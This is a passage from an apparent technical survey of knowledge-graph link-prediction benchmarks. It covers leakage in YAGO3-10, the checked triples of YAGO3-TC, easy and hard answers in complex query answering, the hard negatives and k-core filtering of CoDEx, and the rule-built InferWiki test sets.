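The smaller training set probably explains little of the fall. It has 32% fewer triples, but 87% of the deleted playsFor triples repeated a pair that isAffiliatedTo still records. Having to predict affiliations without the copies has a larger effect. If RotatE does about as well on the remaining relations as before, its MRR on isAffiliatedTo must be between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with 0.61 on the two relations together in the original dataset.

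Deleting a whole relation removes too much, including about 42,000 pairs that appear only in playsFor. Loire and colleagues' procedure would keep both relations and delete only the leaked copies. To predict where Bonells played, a model would then have to use his other clubs and teammates.

### Does playing for a club imply affiliation?

One could object that a model that derives one fact from the other has learned something true about the world, since anyone who plays for a club is affiliated with it. Akrami and colleagues agree that isAffiliatedTo has the broader meaning.

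The objection applies only to predicting playing from affiliation, which is a guess because a coach can be affiliated with a club without playing for it. The affiliation relation also seems to cover politicians, since one of the rules found by Dash and Gonçalves predicts a person's affiliation from the affiliations of other politicians of the same place. Each duplicated pair puts one triple in each relation, so a random split should test both directions about equally often. Even if the objection is right, it applies to only about 1,280 of the 2,561 copyable test triples.

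Whether a test triple in YAGO3-10 leaks depends on whether anyone would know that a player played for a club while the graph lacked the affiliation. The validity of the inference doesn't determine this, as WordNet's hypernyms and hyponyms show.

About 42,000 playsFor triples in the training set have no matching affiliation. The random split can account for only about 2,600 of these gaps, and the other nearly 40,000 existed before it. Filling them would be useful, which makes copying playsFor triples into affiliations less artificial than copying Freebase's inverse triples. But a single rule can fill them all without ranking anything, so success on such test cases is no reason to prefer an elaborate embedding model.

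In the other direction, about 95,000 affiliations have no matching playsFor triple. In some cases the triple is missing from the data, and in others the person never played for the organisation. Telling these cases apart would require real prediction, using evidence beyond the affiliation itself. The standard test does not measure this ability because every playsFor triple in the test set is true, so a model that treats the two relations as identical is not penalised for implying that a politician plays for a party.

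The 87% overlap makes it plausible that YAGO's extraction programs obtained both triples from the same Wikipedia page for most players, but doesn't prove it. If they did, a newly added player would normally have both triples or neither, and most of the copyable test cases would exist because the split put one triple in training and the other in test.

### YAGO3-TC: checking the top candidates

Pezeshkpour and colleagues replaced ranking with triple classification on checked facts. They drew 1,000 triples from YAGO3-10's test set, leaving out isAffiliatedTo to reduce the effect of the duplicates. For each triple, they took the ten tails and ten heads that RotatE scored highest, and did the same with TuckER. Removing repeats left 28,364 triples.

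They labelled some of these automatically. If a relation allows only one answer, every other candidate is false, and so is any candidate of the wrong type. Crowd workers checked the rest using Wikipedia and Google. In the paper's example, they had to pick the teams that the footballer Carles Puyol played for. Three workers answered each question, and a candidate counted as true if at least two chose it. If only one did, as with Real Madrid, two more workers checked it, and both had to agree that it was true. Everything else counted as false. The resulting dataset, YAGO3-TC, has 2,976 true triples and 25,388 false ones. The researchers also included 100 known facts, and the workers marked 96% of them as true. This check doesn't measure how often workers accept false facts.

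To classify triples, a model needs a cut-off score for each relation. Researchers normally set these cut-offs using randomly corrupted triples as the false examples. DistMult's accuracy on YAGO3-10 is 94.9% with such examples. The table shows results on YAGO3-TC. Precision is the share of triples classed as true that are true, recall is the share of true triples that the model classes as true, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The last two rows follow from the label counts.

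| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuckER | 63.3% | 14.4% | 50.3% | 22.3% |
| DistMult | 29.4% | 11.6% | 86.6% | 20.4% |
| RotatE | 27.0% | 10.9% | 83.7% | 19.4% |
| RotatE, cut-offs set on checked triples | 88.6% | 42.1% | 12.8% | 18.9% |
| Entity types only | 32.2% | 11.8% | 84.8% | 20.8% |
| Call everything true | 10.5% | 10.5% | 100% | 19.0% |
| Call everything false | 89.5% | undefined | 0% | 0% |

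No model is more accurate than a baseline that labels every triple false, and none has a much higher F1 than one that labels every triple true. Checking whether the entities have suitable types works about as well as the embedding models. Setting the cut-offs on checked triples makes RotatE more precise, but it then misses most of the true facts.

The test is deliberately hard. Its false triples are mostly the ones that RotatE and TuckER ranked highest, so it concentrates on those two models' mistakes, and the results don't measure error rates for facts in general. They still show that a high rank is weak evidence that a triple is true. Performance also varies greatly by relation. TuckER's precision is 79% on gender, 22% on playsFor and under 2% on birthplace.

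YAGO3-TC does not remove the duplicates either. Pezeshkpour and colleagues left isAffiliatedTo out of the sample, but the models still trained on it, and playsFor is the most common relation in the new test. A model can still use a player's affiliation to infer which team they play for, though this inference is less reliable than the reverse.

### Use since 2020

Akrami and colleagues recommended YAGO3-10-DR as a replacement, but there is little sign that others adopted it. At least two papers from 2025 still test on the original YAGO3-10: *Efficient Relational Context Perception for Knowledge Graph Completion* (January) and *Optimal Embedding Guided Negative Sample Generation for Knowledge Graph Link Prediction* (April). Examples from 2026 are harder to find.

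The April paper mentions the inverse relations in FB15k but gives no similar warning in its description of YAGO3-10. *Efficient Relational Context Perception for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2025) says most of YAGO3-10's triples describe attributes of people such as citizenship, gender and profession. Dettmers and colleagues had described the dataset in almost the same words. However, 64% of its training triples record affiliations and teams.

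## Multi-step questions built on the same splits

Complex query answering extends link prediction to questions that combine several links, such as "Which films did subsidiaries of Time Warner distribute?" The usual test questions come from the random splits of FB15k-237 and of NELL-995, a graph of facts that a program called NELL extracted from web pages. Researchers again compare models by MRR. These questions are often easier than they look. Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues showed in *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* (2024) that a model has to predict only one link for most of the answers, because the others are in the training data.

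### Easy and hard answers

The simplest multi-step question is a chain, in which each link starts from the entity the previous link reached. Other questions require the answer to meet two or three conditions, such as playing the piano and being a rock artist. Some combine a chain with conditions, and some use "or" or "not".

An answer is easy if known links alone lead to it, and hard if every route to it has at least one missing link. At test time, the known links are those in the training and validation sets. Only hard answers count towards the score. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the question sets Ren and Leskovec published in 2020 also leave out questions with more than 100 answers, which makes the task harder. This definition of hard does not distinguish answers that depend on one missing link from those that depend on three.

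### Time Warner and *The Animatrix*

Abbasi and Heindorf (2025), in *CQD-SHAP*, a paper on explaining models' answers, work through the Time Warner question. It has 314 correct answers, and known links lead to 292 of them. One of the 22 hard answers is *The Animatrix*, which depends on two links:

1. Warner Home Video is a subsidiary of Time Warner. This link is missing from training.
2. Warner Home Video distributed *The Animatrix*. This link is in the training set.

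A model that predicts the first link can look up the second. The question has two links, but this answer requires only one prediction.

Following only known links ranks the film 9,811th. CQD, a method that scores each link with an embedding model and combines the scores, ranks it 14th. However, CQD apparently doesn't predict the missing link. It keeps only its ten best candidates for the company in the middle, and here all ten are subsidiaries that the training graph already lists. It must therefore have predicted that one of them, perhaps HBO, distributed the film. The number of missing links is the minimum a model has to predict, and a model can still reach the right answer through a wrong intermediate entity.

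### Counting the missing links

Gregucci and colleagues sorted every pair of a question and a hard answer by which links on its route were missing. If several routes led to the answer, they used the one with the fewest missing links. They call a pair "partial-inference" if some of its links are known and "full-inference" if all are missing.

The same question can have one answer that requires predicting a single missing link and another that requires predicting every link. An example is "Which actor performed in a film that was shot in New York and released on Blu-ray?" For Kirsten Dunst, two of the three links through *Spider-Man 2* are known. For Andy Serkis, all three links through *King Kong* are missing. The table shows how common these two extremes are. The remaining question-answer pairs require predicting more than one link, but not all.

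| Type of question | FB15k-237: one link to predict | FB15k-237: all links | NELL-995: one link to predict | NELL-995: all links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link chain | 98.1% | 1.9% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Three-link chain | 97.2% | 0.1% | 95.6% | 0.1% |
| Two conditions | 96.0% | 4.0% | 94.0% | 6.0% |
| Three conditions | 91.6% | 0.2% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Two-link chain plus a condition | 86.8% | 0.2% | 49.5% | 0.9% |
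| Two conditions, then a link | 96.7% | 0.1% | 96.2% | 0.2% |

Random splitting largely explains why most hard answers depend on only one missing link. The test set holds 6.6% of FB15k-237's triples. If each link were independently missing with that probability, a question-answer pair with two conditions would have one missing link 12.3% of the time and two 0.43% of the time. About 3.4% of hard answers would then require predicting both links, close to the actual 4.0%. For three conditions, the same calculation predicts that 93% of hard answers have one missing link, compared with the actual 91.6%. Chains have even fewer pairs with every link missing, probably because several routes can lead to the same answer and only the easiest one counts.

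The one exception in NELL-995 is questions that combine a chain with a condition. Half of their pairs need two or more predictions, about five times as many as would if the gaps were independent.

### Scores by number of missing links

Gregucci and colleagues then scored seven methods separately on each group. The table shows QTO's MRR on FB15k-237. QTO had the best overall score on most question types.

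| Type of question | All pairs | One link to predict | All links to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link chain | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.040 |
| Three-link chain | 0.156 | 0.158 | 0.050 |
| Two conditions | 0.397 | 0.408 | 0.057 |
| Three conditions | 0.546 | 0.564 | 0.054 |
| Two-link chain plus a condition | 0.338 | 0.359 | 0.073 |
| Two conditions, then a link | 0.247 | 0.253 | 0.081 |

The first two columns are nearly the same because almost all pairs need only one prediction. A published score for three-condition questions is therefore very weak evidence of whether a model can predict three links together.

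The last column covers only the pairs with all three links missing, about 75 of the 37,745 three-condition pairs. Small differences between models in that column may be noise.

Pairs with one missing link vary in difficulty, although each has only one link to predict and Gregucci and colleagues describe them as reducing to link prediction. QTO's MRR is 0.467 on ordinary single-link questions. With one missing link, its MRR is 0.167 on two-link chains and 0.564 on questions with three conditions. In a chain, the method has to find the right intermediate entity without knowing which link is missing, and CQD's scores fall as the number of known intermediate entities grows. In questions with several conditions, the known links help by narrowing the candidates.

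### Looking up what is already known

Gregucci and colleagues made one change to CQD to test how much the known links matter. Their version, CQD-Hybrid, gives every link in the training set a score of 1 and scales the scores of all predicted links to between 0 and 0.9, so a known link always scores higher than a predicted one.

An example from Abbasi and Heindorf shows why this can help. They asked CQD for rock artists who play the piano. The graph records that Paul Weller is a rock artist but not that he plays the piano. CQD predicted both links and ranked him 61st. When the researchers looked up the rock link and predicted only the piano link, he rose to 33rd. (CQD's first choice was Billy Joel. The benchmark counts him as wrong, although he is a rock pianist, so this is another true answer missing from the data.)

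CQD-Hybrid raised the MRR on three-condition questions from 0.485 to 0.527 on FB15k-237 and from 0.518 to 0.578 on NELL-995. Across both datasets, it beat all the methods without explicit lookup in 9 of 14 comparisons. Gregucci and colleagues conclude that memorised training links explain much of the performance on these benchmarks. The improvement also implies that CQD had memorised those links imperfectly, since lookup would add little to a model that already scored every known link correctly.

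### The rebalanced benchmarks

Gregucci and colleagues built new question sets, FB15k-237+H and NELL-995+H, from the same graphs and splits. For each type of question, they sampled 10,000 pairs for every simpler type it can reduce to and another 10,000 with all links missing. Two-link chains, for example, have 10,000 pairs with one missing link and 10,000 with two. They also added four-link chains and four-condition questions. No relation or named entity could appear in more than 20% of the pairs of any type. The United States appeared in 30% of the old three-condition questions on FB15k-237.

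QTO's scores fell sharply on most types:

| Type of question | FB15k-237 | FB15k-237+H | NELL-995 | NELL-995+H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link chain | 0.166 | 0.049 | 0.247 | 0.098 |
| Three-link chain | 0.156 | 0.037 | 0.226 | 0.080 |
| Two conditions | 0.397 | 0.087 | 0.442 | 0.146 |
| Three conditions | 0.546 | 0.101 | 0.562 | 0.158 |
| Two-link chain plus a condition | 0.338 | 0.061 | 0.328 | 0.176 |
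| Two conditions, then a link | 0.247 | 0.135 | 0.282 | 0.211 |

No method leads on most question types any more. But the new overall scores are less balanced than the sampling suggests. On two-link chains in FB15k-237+H, QTO has an MRR of 0.144 on pairs with one missing link and 0.038 on pairs with two. The groups are the same size, so weighting them equally would give an overall score of 0.091, but the actual score is 0.049. The results of all seven methods imply that the easier half of the pairs supplies only about a tenth of the weight. This is probably because the metric averages over the answers to each question before averaging over questions, so an answer counts for less if its question has many others. The old overall scores reflect almost only the easiest pairs and the new ones mostly reflect the hardest, so comparing them exaggerates the fall, and the scores for each group are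 more informative.

CQD-Hybrid looks up known links and gives them the top score. On two-condition questions in FB15k-237+H, it does better than CQD when one link is missing (0.220 against 0.184) but only half as well when both are (0.054 against 0.108). This is probably because it ranks wrong candidates that meet one condition through a known link above right ones whose links are both missing.

A different problem lowered scores on "or" questions. When Gregucci and colleagues removed answers that satisfy only one of the two conditions, the MRR of GNN-QE, a neural method, rose from 0.162 to 0.407 on FB15k-237. They treat the earlier low score as an artefact. However, a film released in Norway is a correct answer to "released in Norway or with a make-up artist in the crew", whether or not it had a make-up artist. The filter keeps only answers that a model can find in two ways, so it also makes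 the test easier.

### Why a known link is not a stored copy

In WN18RR or YAGO3-10, one training triple can contain the whole test fact. The training triple for *The Animatrix* gives only the film's distributor, which answers part of the question, and lookup alone is not enough to get from Time Warner to the film.

The known link also counts as legitimate evidence, because someone using an incomplete graph would have the distributor on record and could reasonably rely on it. Gregucci and colleagues refer to "leakage" of intermediate links, in quotation marks, but this is not leakage under the stricter definition. Researchers misinterpret the scores when they take success on a three-link question as evidence of three-step inference.

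The best defence of the old benchmarks is that real questions also mix known and missing links. Gregucci and colleagues accept this, arguing that it would be wasteful to ignore the training graph. A method that fills one gap and looks up the rest is useful, and a test with only missing links would be unrealistic too.

The defence can't justify the particular mix, which depends on how many triples the split happens to remove. Real graphs can have far larger gaps, such as the missing birthplaces in Freebase. If half of all links were missing independently, a third of the hard answers to two-condition questions would require predicting both links, compared with 4% in FB15k-237. Real gaps may also cluster, since an obscure film is likely to lack several facts at once.

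### Counting paths instead of training a model

The rebalanced questions remove most of the advantage from known links, but frequency can still help. Brunink, Daza and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Counting Still Counts* with RELAX, a training-free method that resembles a frequency baseline for multi-step questions. To find the country where Aaron Judge's baseball team is located, RELAX ignores Judge and counts the paths from any player through any team to each country. It breaks ties by counting only the last relation, and then by counting links of any kind that point to each candidate.

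The table compares its MRR with the range for five trained methods.

| Type of question | FB15k-237+H: RELAX | FB15k-237+H: trained | NELL-995+H: RELAX | NELL-995+H: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single link | 0.315 | 0.406–0.467 | 0.351 | 0.389–0.604 |
| Two-link chain | 0.040 | 0.044–0.052 | 0.056 | 0.061–0.098 |
| Three-link chain | 0.039 | 0.024–0.040 | 0.052 | 0.041–0.080 |
| Three conditions | 0.052 | 0.072–0.128 | 0.121 | 0.102–0.236 |

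Trained methods are clearly better than RELAX on single links and usually better on conditions. On three-link chains in FB15k-237+H, none beats RELAX by more than 0.001, even though RELAX ignores the entity the question is about.

Brunink and colleagues also found that RELAX and the trained methods rank different entities highly on complex questions, and concluded that the methods pick up complementary patterns. The evidence for this is weaker. With MRRs around 0.04, most of the top-ranked entities are wrong, and two methods can easily make different mistakes. Combining RELAX with QTO raised the MRR on two-link chains in FB15k-237+H from 0.053 to 0.071, but the combination used whichever ranking scored better on each question, which requires knowing the answers. Selecting rankings this way would improve the score even if the two methods' errors differed only by chance.

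Newer methods have not changed these results much. *Efficient and Scalable Neural-Symbolic Search for Complex Query Answering* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced NLISA, which saves time by searching only the most promising entities. The paper tests NLISA mainly on the older question sets, but also on the rebalanced ones. On FB15k-237+H, NLISA has the best or joint-best score on 5 of 14 question types. Its MRR on three-link chains is 0.036, slightly below the 0.039 that RELAX gets by counting.

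## CoDEx: a cleaned Wikidata dataset with checked false statements

FB15k-237 and WN18RR are repaired versions of older datasets, and each still has faults. Safavi and Koutra instead built three new graphs from Wikidata and published them in 2020 as CoDEx. They removed overlapping relations before splitting the data and added thousands of plausible statements that they had checked by hand and labelled false. The cleaning made frequency counting much less effective than it is on FB15k-237. Testing models on the checked false statements shows how much their apparent accuracy depends on the false examples used in the test.

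### From Wikidata to three datasets

Safavi and Koutra began with a handwritten list of entity types and relations from 13 domains, including business, medicine and religion. The types include airline, journalist and religious text, and the relations include "airline alliance" and "notable works". They then retrieved Wikidata triples with a listed relation and a head entity of a listed type. This gave them 1,156,222 triples with 380,038 entities and 75 relations.

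The CoDEx graphs are k-cores of this collection. The k-core of a graph is the largest part of it in which every entity has at least k links within that part. A program finds it by deleting every entity with fewer than k links, which can leave others with too few, and repeating this until all the remaining entities have at least k.

| | k | Entities | Relations | True triples | Checked false triples |
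|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDEx-S | 15 | 2,034 | 42 | 36,543 | 3,655 |
| CoDEx-M | 10 | 17,050 | 51 | 206,205 | 20,621 |
| CoDEx-L | 5 | 77,951 | 69 | 612,437 | none |

CoDEx also excludes any relation that shares more than 50% of its entity pairs with another, in the same direction or in reverse. This is much stricter than the 97% threshold used for FB15k-237, and it would also have caught YAGO3-10's two relations for players and teams. After this filtering, the graphs were each split at random, with 90% of triples for training and 5% each for validation and testing. Every entity in the validation and test sets also occurs in training, so CoDEx avoids the unseen entities that lower scores on WN18RR.

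After k-core filtering, CoDEx-M keeps only 4.5% of the entities that Safavi and Koutra collected. The filter removes entities with few links, which are probably missing the most facts. Li audited ten other benchmarks for this kind of selection and found that seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have evaluated. Safavi and Koutra also released their full collection, so researchers could test whether models rank in the same order on the entities that the filter removed.

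### Why random false statements are too easy

Researchers usually make false triples for triple classification by replacing the tail of a true triple with a random entity, which often produces nonsense. Safavi and Koutra's labelling instructions include an example in which Canada's foundational text is Vietnamese cuisine. A model can reject this triple without any information about Canada, because a cuisine is not a text.

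*Are We Wasting Time?* (2024) shows how many candidates a program can dismiss this easily. In three datasets, a filter called L-WD ruled out 58% (about 4.0 million), 43% (about 3.9 million) and 5% (about 144 million) of the candidates. Only 4, 0 and 35 of the candidates it ruled out were part of a triple in the data.

A slightly better method draws replacement tails according to how often they occur as tails. Safavi and Koutra also tried this, but they counted occurrences over the whole graph rather than within each relation, so a country that often occurs as a tail could still be drawn as somebody's occupation.

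### Making and checking the hard negatives

To get false triples that a model could not reject by type alone, Safavi and Koutra used the mistakes of trained models:

1. They trained five embedding models (RESCAL, TransE, ComplEx, ConvE and TuckER) and had each one predict the tails of triples in the dataset.
2. They kept a predicted tail if it was in the model's top ten, had the same type as the true tail, and did not complete a triple in the graph.
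3. They labelled each resulting triple true or false by hand, using Wikipedia, Wikidata and, if necessary, a web search.
4. From the triples labelled false, they drew one for every true triple in the validation and test sets.

One of these hard negatives lists Frédéric Chopin's occupation as conductor, when he was a pianist and composer. Another lists Vatican City as a member of UNESCO. The city is a World Heritage Site but not a member state.

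Two native English speakers then labelled the same random sample of 100 candidates. On average, their labels agreed with Safavi and Koutra's 89.5% of the time, which implies 21 disagreements in 200 judgements. In 17 of these (81%), Safavi and Koutra had chosen "true" and the outside annotator "false". These disagreements don't affect the hard negatives, which include only triples that Safavi and Koutra labelled false. Only the other four suggest that a true statement could have entered the test as a false one.

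### Classification results

For each relation, Safavi and Koutra chose the cut-off score that gave the highest accuracy on the validation set. The table shows test-set accuracy for the three kinds of false triple.

| Model | CoDEx-M: random | CoDEx-M: by frequency | CoDEx-M: hard | CoDEx-S: random | CoDEx-S: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 98.6% | 93.2% | 79.7% | 97.4% | 82.9% |
| ComplEx | 98.4% | 93.0% | 82.4% | 97.5% | 83.6% |
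| ConvE | 97.9% | 93.4% | 82.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| RESCAL | 97.7% | 92.1% | 81.8% | 97.2% | 84.3% |
| TuckER | 97.7% | 92.0% | 82.3% | 97.3% | 84.0% |

ComplEx misclassifies 1.6% of the CoDEx-M triples when the false ones are random and 17.6% when they are hard. The true triples are the same in both tests. Safavi and Koutra suspect that researchers stopped using triple classification because high scores on random false triples made it seem nearly solved.

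The ranking of the models also changes. TransE is the most accurate on CoDEx-M with random negatives and the least accurate with hard ones. This reversal is too large to be chance, since sampling error on a test of about 20,600 triples is only around 0.3 percentage points per model. The other changes are less certain, because ConvE, ComplEx and TuckER are within 0.3 points of one another on CoDEx-M's hard negatives, and on CoDEx-S, which has about 3,700 test triples, the best and worst models differ by only 1.4 points. Safavi and Koutra conclude that triple classification requires different architectures from link prediction, but apart from TransE's drop in rank, these results are weak evidence for that.

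The 82% accuracy on CoDEx is hard to compare directly with the results on YAGO3-TC, the checked version of YAGO3-10, where no model did better than calling every triple false. The tests differ in two ways that favour CoDEx. Half of CoDEx's triples are true, so always giving the same answer scores 50%, while calling every triple false scores 90% on YAGO3-TC, where only a tenth are true. CoDEx also has hard negatives in its validation set, so researchers can set the cut-offs on the kind of false triple that the test contains, whereas most of the YAGO3-TC results used cut-offs from random negatives.

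Safavi and Koutra did not run a frequency or type baseline on the hard negatives, so it is unclear how much of the 82% requires knowledge of the particular entity. The test also covers only false tails, since they used the models to generate replacement tails but not heads.

### When the tested models choose the test

A false triple can enter CoDEx only if one of the five models ranked its tail in the top ten, so each of these models is tested on some of its own worst mistakes. A sixth model that makes different mistakes would be tested only on the other models' errors and might look better than it should in comparison.

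Li analysed a related problem in a November 2026 paper. Some benchmarks for language models drop questions that too many models on a panel answer correctly. Li proves that if the answers used for this filtering also count towards the score, a panel member's own vote can never raise its score. When the other members are evenly split, the benchmark keeps the question only if that model gets it wrong.

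Li measured the penalty on stored results from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. A model's vote lowered its own score by 4.07 percentage points on a panel of eight and by 0.39 on a panel of 96. The penalty also affected answers that weren't used in the filtering. When eight models voted on one version of the prompts, their scores on another version fell by 1.24 points.

Li did not test CoDEx, and the proof does not directly apply to it. CoDEx selects triples by a model's ranking but scores the model on a yes-or-no decision, so the effect could go in either direction. A similar effect probably exists, though, and CoDEx used only five models. It could have contributed to TransE's fall. If TransE's wrong answers differ most from those of the other models, more of the hard negatives would be mistakes that only TransE makes. Safavi and Koutra do not report which model proposed each triple,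 so this explanation can't be distinguished from a real weakness in TransE.

Li found further evidence that the choice of false candidates can change how models rank. Li trained models on a larger graph than WN18RR and tested them on WN18RR's queries, adding as candidates 71,094 WordNet word senses that the dataset leaves out. Measured by AUC, the share of wrong candidates that score below the right answer, DistMult led ConvE by 0.006 on the original candidates but trailed it by 0.010 on the full set. However, this was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models, and DistMult kept its lead in MRR. The reversal also disappeared when Li weighted the added word senses to match the original ones in number of links.

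The effect was larger in biology. Li cites earlier work by the same author on predicting where proteins undergo chemical modification, in which an improved model beat its predecessor on the benchmark's negatives but lost to it on rebuilt ones in seven of eight tasks. In a study of drugs and their protein targets, however, harder negatives lowered every model's score without changing the order of the two trained models. Researchers therefore have to check, for each benchmark, whether changing the negatives reorders the models.

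### True facts among the false ones

The candidates that models rank highest are also the ones most likely to be true facts missing from the graph. *HaSa* (2023), a paper on training with hard negatives, tested this by removing 30% of the triples from WN18RR and FB15k-237 and generating false triples for the rest. Some of these supposedly false triples were among those removed, and therefore true, which happened far more often with hard negatives than with simple random ones.

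A test like CoDEx's therefore needs manual labelling, because checking candidates only against the graph can let true statements through as negatives. *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (2024) provides 50 candidates of the right type for each test query and checks only that they do not complete a triple in the graph. For the triple linking the genre indie rock to the band Oasis, one of the genres treated as wrong is pop rock, which some listeners would accept. The paper also warns that negatives can reflect the biases of the method that generates them. If a single rule about capitals supplied all 50 candidates for a query about cities, every candidate would be a capital.

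CoDEx instructs annotators to label a statement "false" if they find no reliable and specific support for it, which biases the labels towards "false". This brings back part of the closed-world assumption, because a true statement can be labelled false when support for it is missing from the web, rather than from the graph. The k-core filter probably limits this bias, since it favours well-documented entities.

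The instructions also require annotators to reject some statements that are literally true. If a musician is known mainly for singing, annotators should reject "guitarist" as an occupation even if the musician plays the guitar. A model that accepts the statement is then marked wrong. Occupation is the most common relation in CoDEx-M, so this rule could affect many triples. The 89.5% agreement can't reveal the problem, because the outside annotators followed the same instructions.

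CoDEx's link prediction test does not use the hard negatives, and it still penalises models for true but unrecorded answers. *Re-thinking Knowledge Graph Completion Evaluation from an Information Retrieval Perspective* (2022) studies this problem under the name "label sparsity". Safavi and Koutra had labelled some of the models' top-ranked answers as true, and adding these to the filter would have removed some of the unfair penalties.

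### Symmetric relations and the random split

Like WN18RR, CoDEx dropped overlapping relations but kept symmetric ones. Its five symmetric relations are diplomatic relation, shares border with, sibling, spouse and unmarried partner. They account for 17.46% of the triples in CoDEx-S, 4.01% in CoDEx-M and 3.29% in CoDEx-L.

Safavi and Koutra counted a relation as symmetric if at least half of its pairs occur in both directions. With 90% of triples in the training set, 8% to 16% of CoDEx-S's test triples should therefore have a reversed copy there. The range is about 2% to 4% for CoDEx-M and 1.5% to 3% for CoDEx-L. All three ranges are well below WN18RR's 33.57%.

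On CoDEx-S, symmetric relations are still common enough to determine much of the ranking. Safavi and Koutra report the MRR of four models on diplomatic relation, the most frequent of the five symmetric relations. The last column below is an estimate that assumes each model does as well on the other four as on diplomatic relation.

| Model | CoDEx-S, all relations | Diplomatic relation | Estimate for non-symmetric relations |
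|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.465 | 0.859 | 0.38 |
| ConvE | 0.444 | 0.793 | 0.37 |
| RESCAL | 0.404 | 0.490 | 0.39 |
| TransE | 0.354 | 0.281 | 0.37 |

On this estimate, the gap between ComplEx and TransE shrinks from 0.11 to about 0.01 without the symmetric relations. CoDEx-M and CoDEx-L are safer choices for comparing models.

Safavi and Koutra consider symmetric relations, such as marriage, a strength of CoDEx. Whether these relations count as leakage depends on whether Wikidata's editors usually record such facts on both entities' pages at once.

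The datasets also contain evidence for multi-step inference. The rule miner AMIE found 93 rules of two or three steps in CoDEx-L, and 31.84% of its triples take part in at least one, compared with 16.55% in CoDEx-M and 10.09% in CoDEx-S. One of the CoDEx-L rules infers an organisation's country from its founder's citizenship, with a confidence of 0.709. Safavi and Koutra say that TuckER is the best at this kind of inference, but on the relation they give as an example, it scores 0.465 and RESCAL scores 0.464.

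### Scores in 2025 and 2026

CoDEx-M now often serves as training data. *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) introduced ULTRA, a model that learns how relations connect, which lets it run on graphs it has never seen. ULTRA is trained on WN18RR, FB15k-237 and CoDEx-M. *How Expressive are Knowledge Graph Foundation Models?* (2025) compares ULTRA with MOTIF, a newer model of the same kind. *SEMMA* (2025) adds relation descriptions written by a language model, and *Geometric Structural Knowledge Graph Foundation Model* (2025) uses the same three graphs for training.

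Other researchers use CoDEx to test models that generate answers as text. Luu, Thapa and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Graph Structure in Seq2Seq Models for Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*, chose it as their only benchmark because its design limits leakage. Their model, GA-S2S, also uses the facts surrounding the entity in the query.

| Model | CoDEx-S (MRR) | CoDEx-M (MRR) | CoDEx-L (MRR) |
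|---|---|---|---|
| Best embedding model in 2020 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.309 |
| ULTRA | 0.490 | 0.372 | 0.343 |
| MOTIF | 0.490 | 0.361 | 0.355 |
| SEMMA | 0.479 | 0.376 | 0.349 |
| GA-S2S | 0.331 | 0.289 | 0.297 |

ULTRA, MOTIF and SEMMA trained on CoDEx-M but not on CoDEx-S or CoDEx-L, so their papers treat those two as unseen graphs. But Safavi and Koutra built CoDEx-S, CoDEx-M and CoDEx-L from the 15-core, 10-core and 5-core of the same graph, and each of these cores lies inside the next. Apart from any triples lost when they removed relations, all of CoDEx-S should therefore be in CoDEx-M. If they split the graphs independently, about 90% of CoDEx-S's test triples and about 30% of CoDEx-L's are in CoDEx-M's training set. *SEMMA* reports that 30 of the 54 graphs in its evaluation share triples with the training graphs.

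*Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024) measured the effect on new test sets drawn from CoDEx-M. When its researchers retrained ULTRA without CoDEx-M, Hits@10 fell from 50.2% to 46.6% on one test set and from 50.4% to 45.7% on another. Part of each drop may have come from less training on Wikidata's relations, so the drops are probably an upper limit on the gain from having seen the test triples.

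In *Recipe-Controlled Decoder Audit for Structural Knowledge-Graph Completion*, Shan and Luo (2026) report MRRs of 0.538 on CoDEx-M and 0.540 on CoDEx-L for plain ComplEx, much higher than the 0.337 and 0.294 it scored in 2020. They caution that their results are not directly comparable with published ones. Better training seems unlikely to explain a gain of 0.2 on CoDEx-M, because Safavi and Koutra had searched a wide range of settings, including the same type of loss function and larger vectors.

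One possible explanation is that the new scores average over tail queries only. Naming a person's occupation is much easier than finding the one missing person who has it. Consistent with this, Shan and Luo's ComplEx has an ordinary score of 0.485 on WN18RR, where the direction should matter less because a third of the test facts can be copied from the training data in either direction. The explanation is only a guess, since they cite the standard protocol, which includes both directions. Comparisons within their own experiments are more reliable. ComplEx beats DistMult by only 0.010 on CoDEx-M, and adding a neural network that combines information from neighbouring entities lowers ComplEx's score by 0.049.

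Newer work still often removes triples at random. *OMNIA* (2026), which uses language models to complete graphs, hides a random 20% of the triples in its CoDEx-M data. It repeats this five times, which shows how much the results vary but does not reduce leakage.

All the scores in the table above are for link prediction, which does not use the hard negatives. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues returned to triple classification in 2025 and credited CoDEx with addressing the weakness of random negatives. But they did not manually check that their own false triples were actually false and not just missing facts, as CoDEx did for its hard negatives.

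## Test sets built from rules: InferWiki and the inferential benchmarks

Critics also make the opposite complaint about random splits, that some test triples have no support in the training data. *Are Missing Links Predictable?* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from FB15k-237. The query is for the location of a person called David, and the answer is Florida. The related training triples record only that David was born in Atlanta and has US nationality, and even a human couldn't infer Florida from that. When a model fails on such a query, we can't tell whether the model is weak or the query is impossible to answer from the training data.

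Researchers can build a test set from if-then rules by including only triples that one of the rules derives from the training data. Some small handmade datasets already worked this way. One of them, Countries, has 272 entities and two relations, and an embedding model from 2016 almost solved it. Cao and colleagues wanted a larger and more varied dataset whose test triples could all be inferred, so they built InferWiki, using a program to find the rules.

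### Mining rules with AnyBURL

The program was AnyBURL, which also serves as a rule-based model for link prediction. According to *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (2026), it takes random walks through a graph and turns them into rules by replacing the entities with variables. Suppose a walk leads from Savannah Brinson to her husband, LeBron James, and on to his son, Bronny James, and the graph also records Brinson as Bronny's mother. Replacing the names gives this rule:

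(x, spouse, y) and (x, father of, z) → (y, mother of, z)

The triples before the arrow are the rule's premises, and the triple after it is the conclusion.

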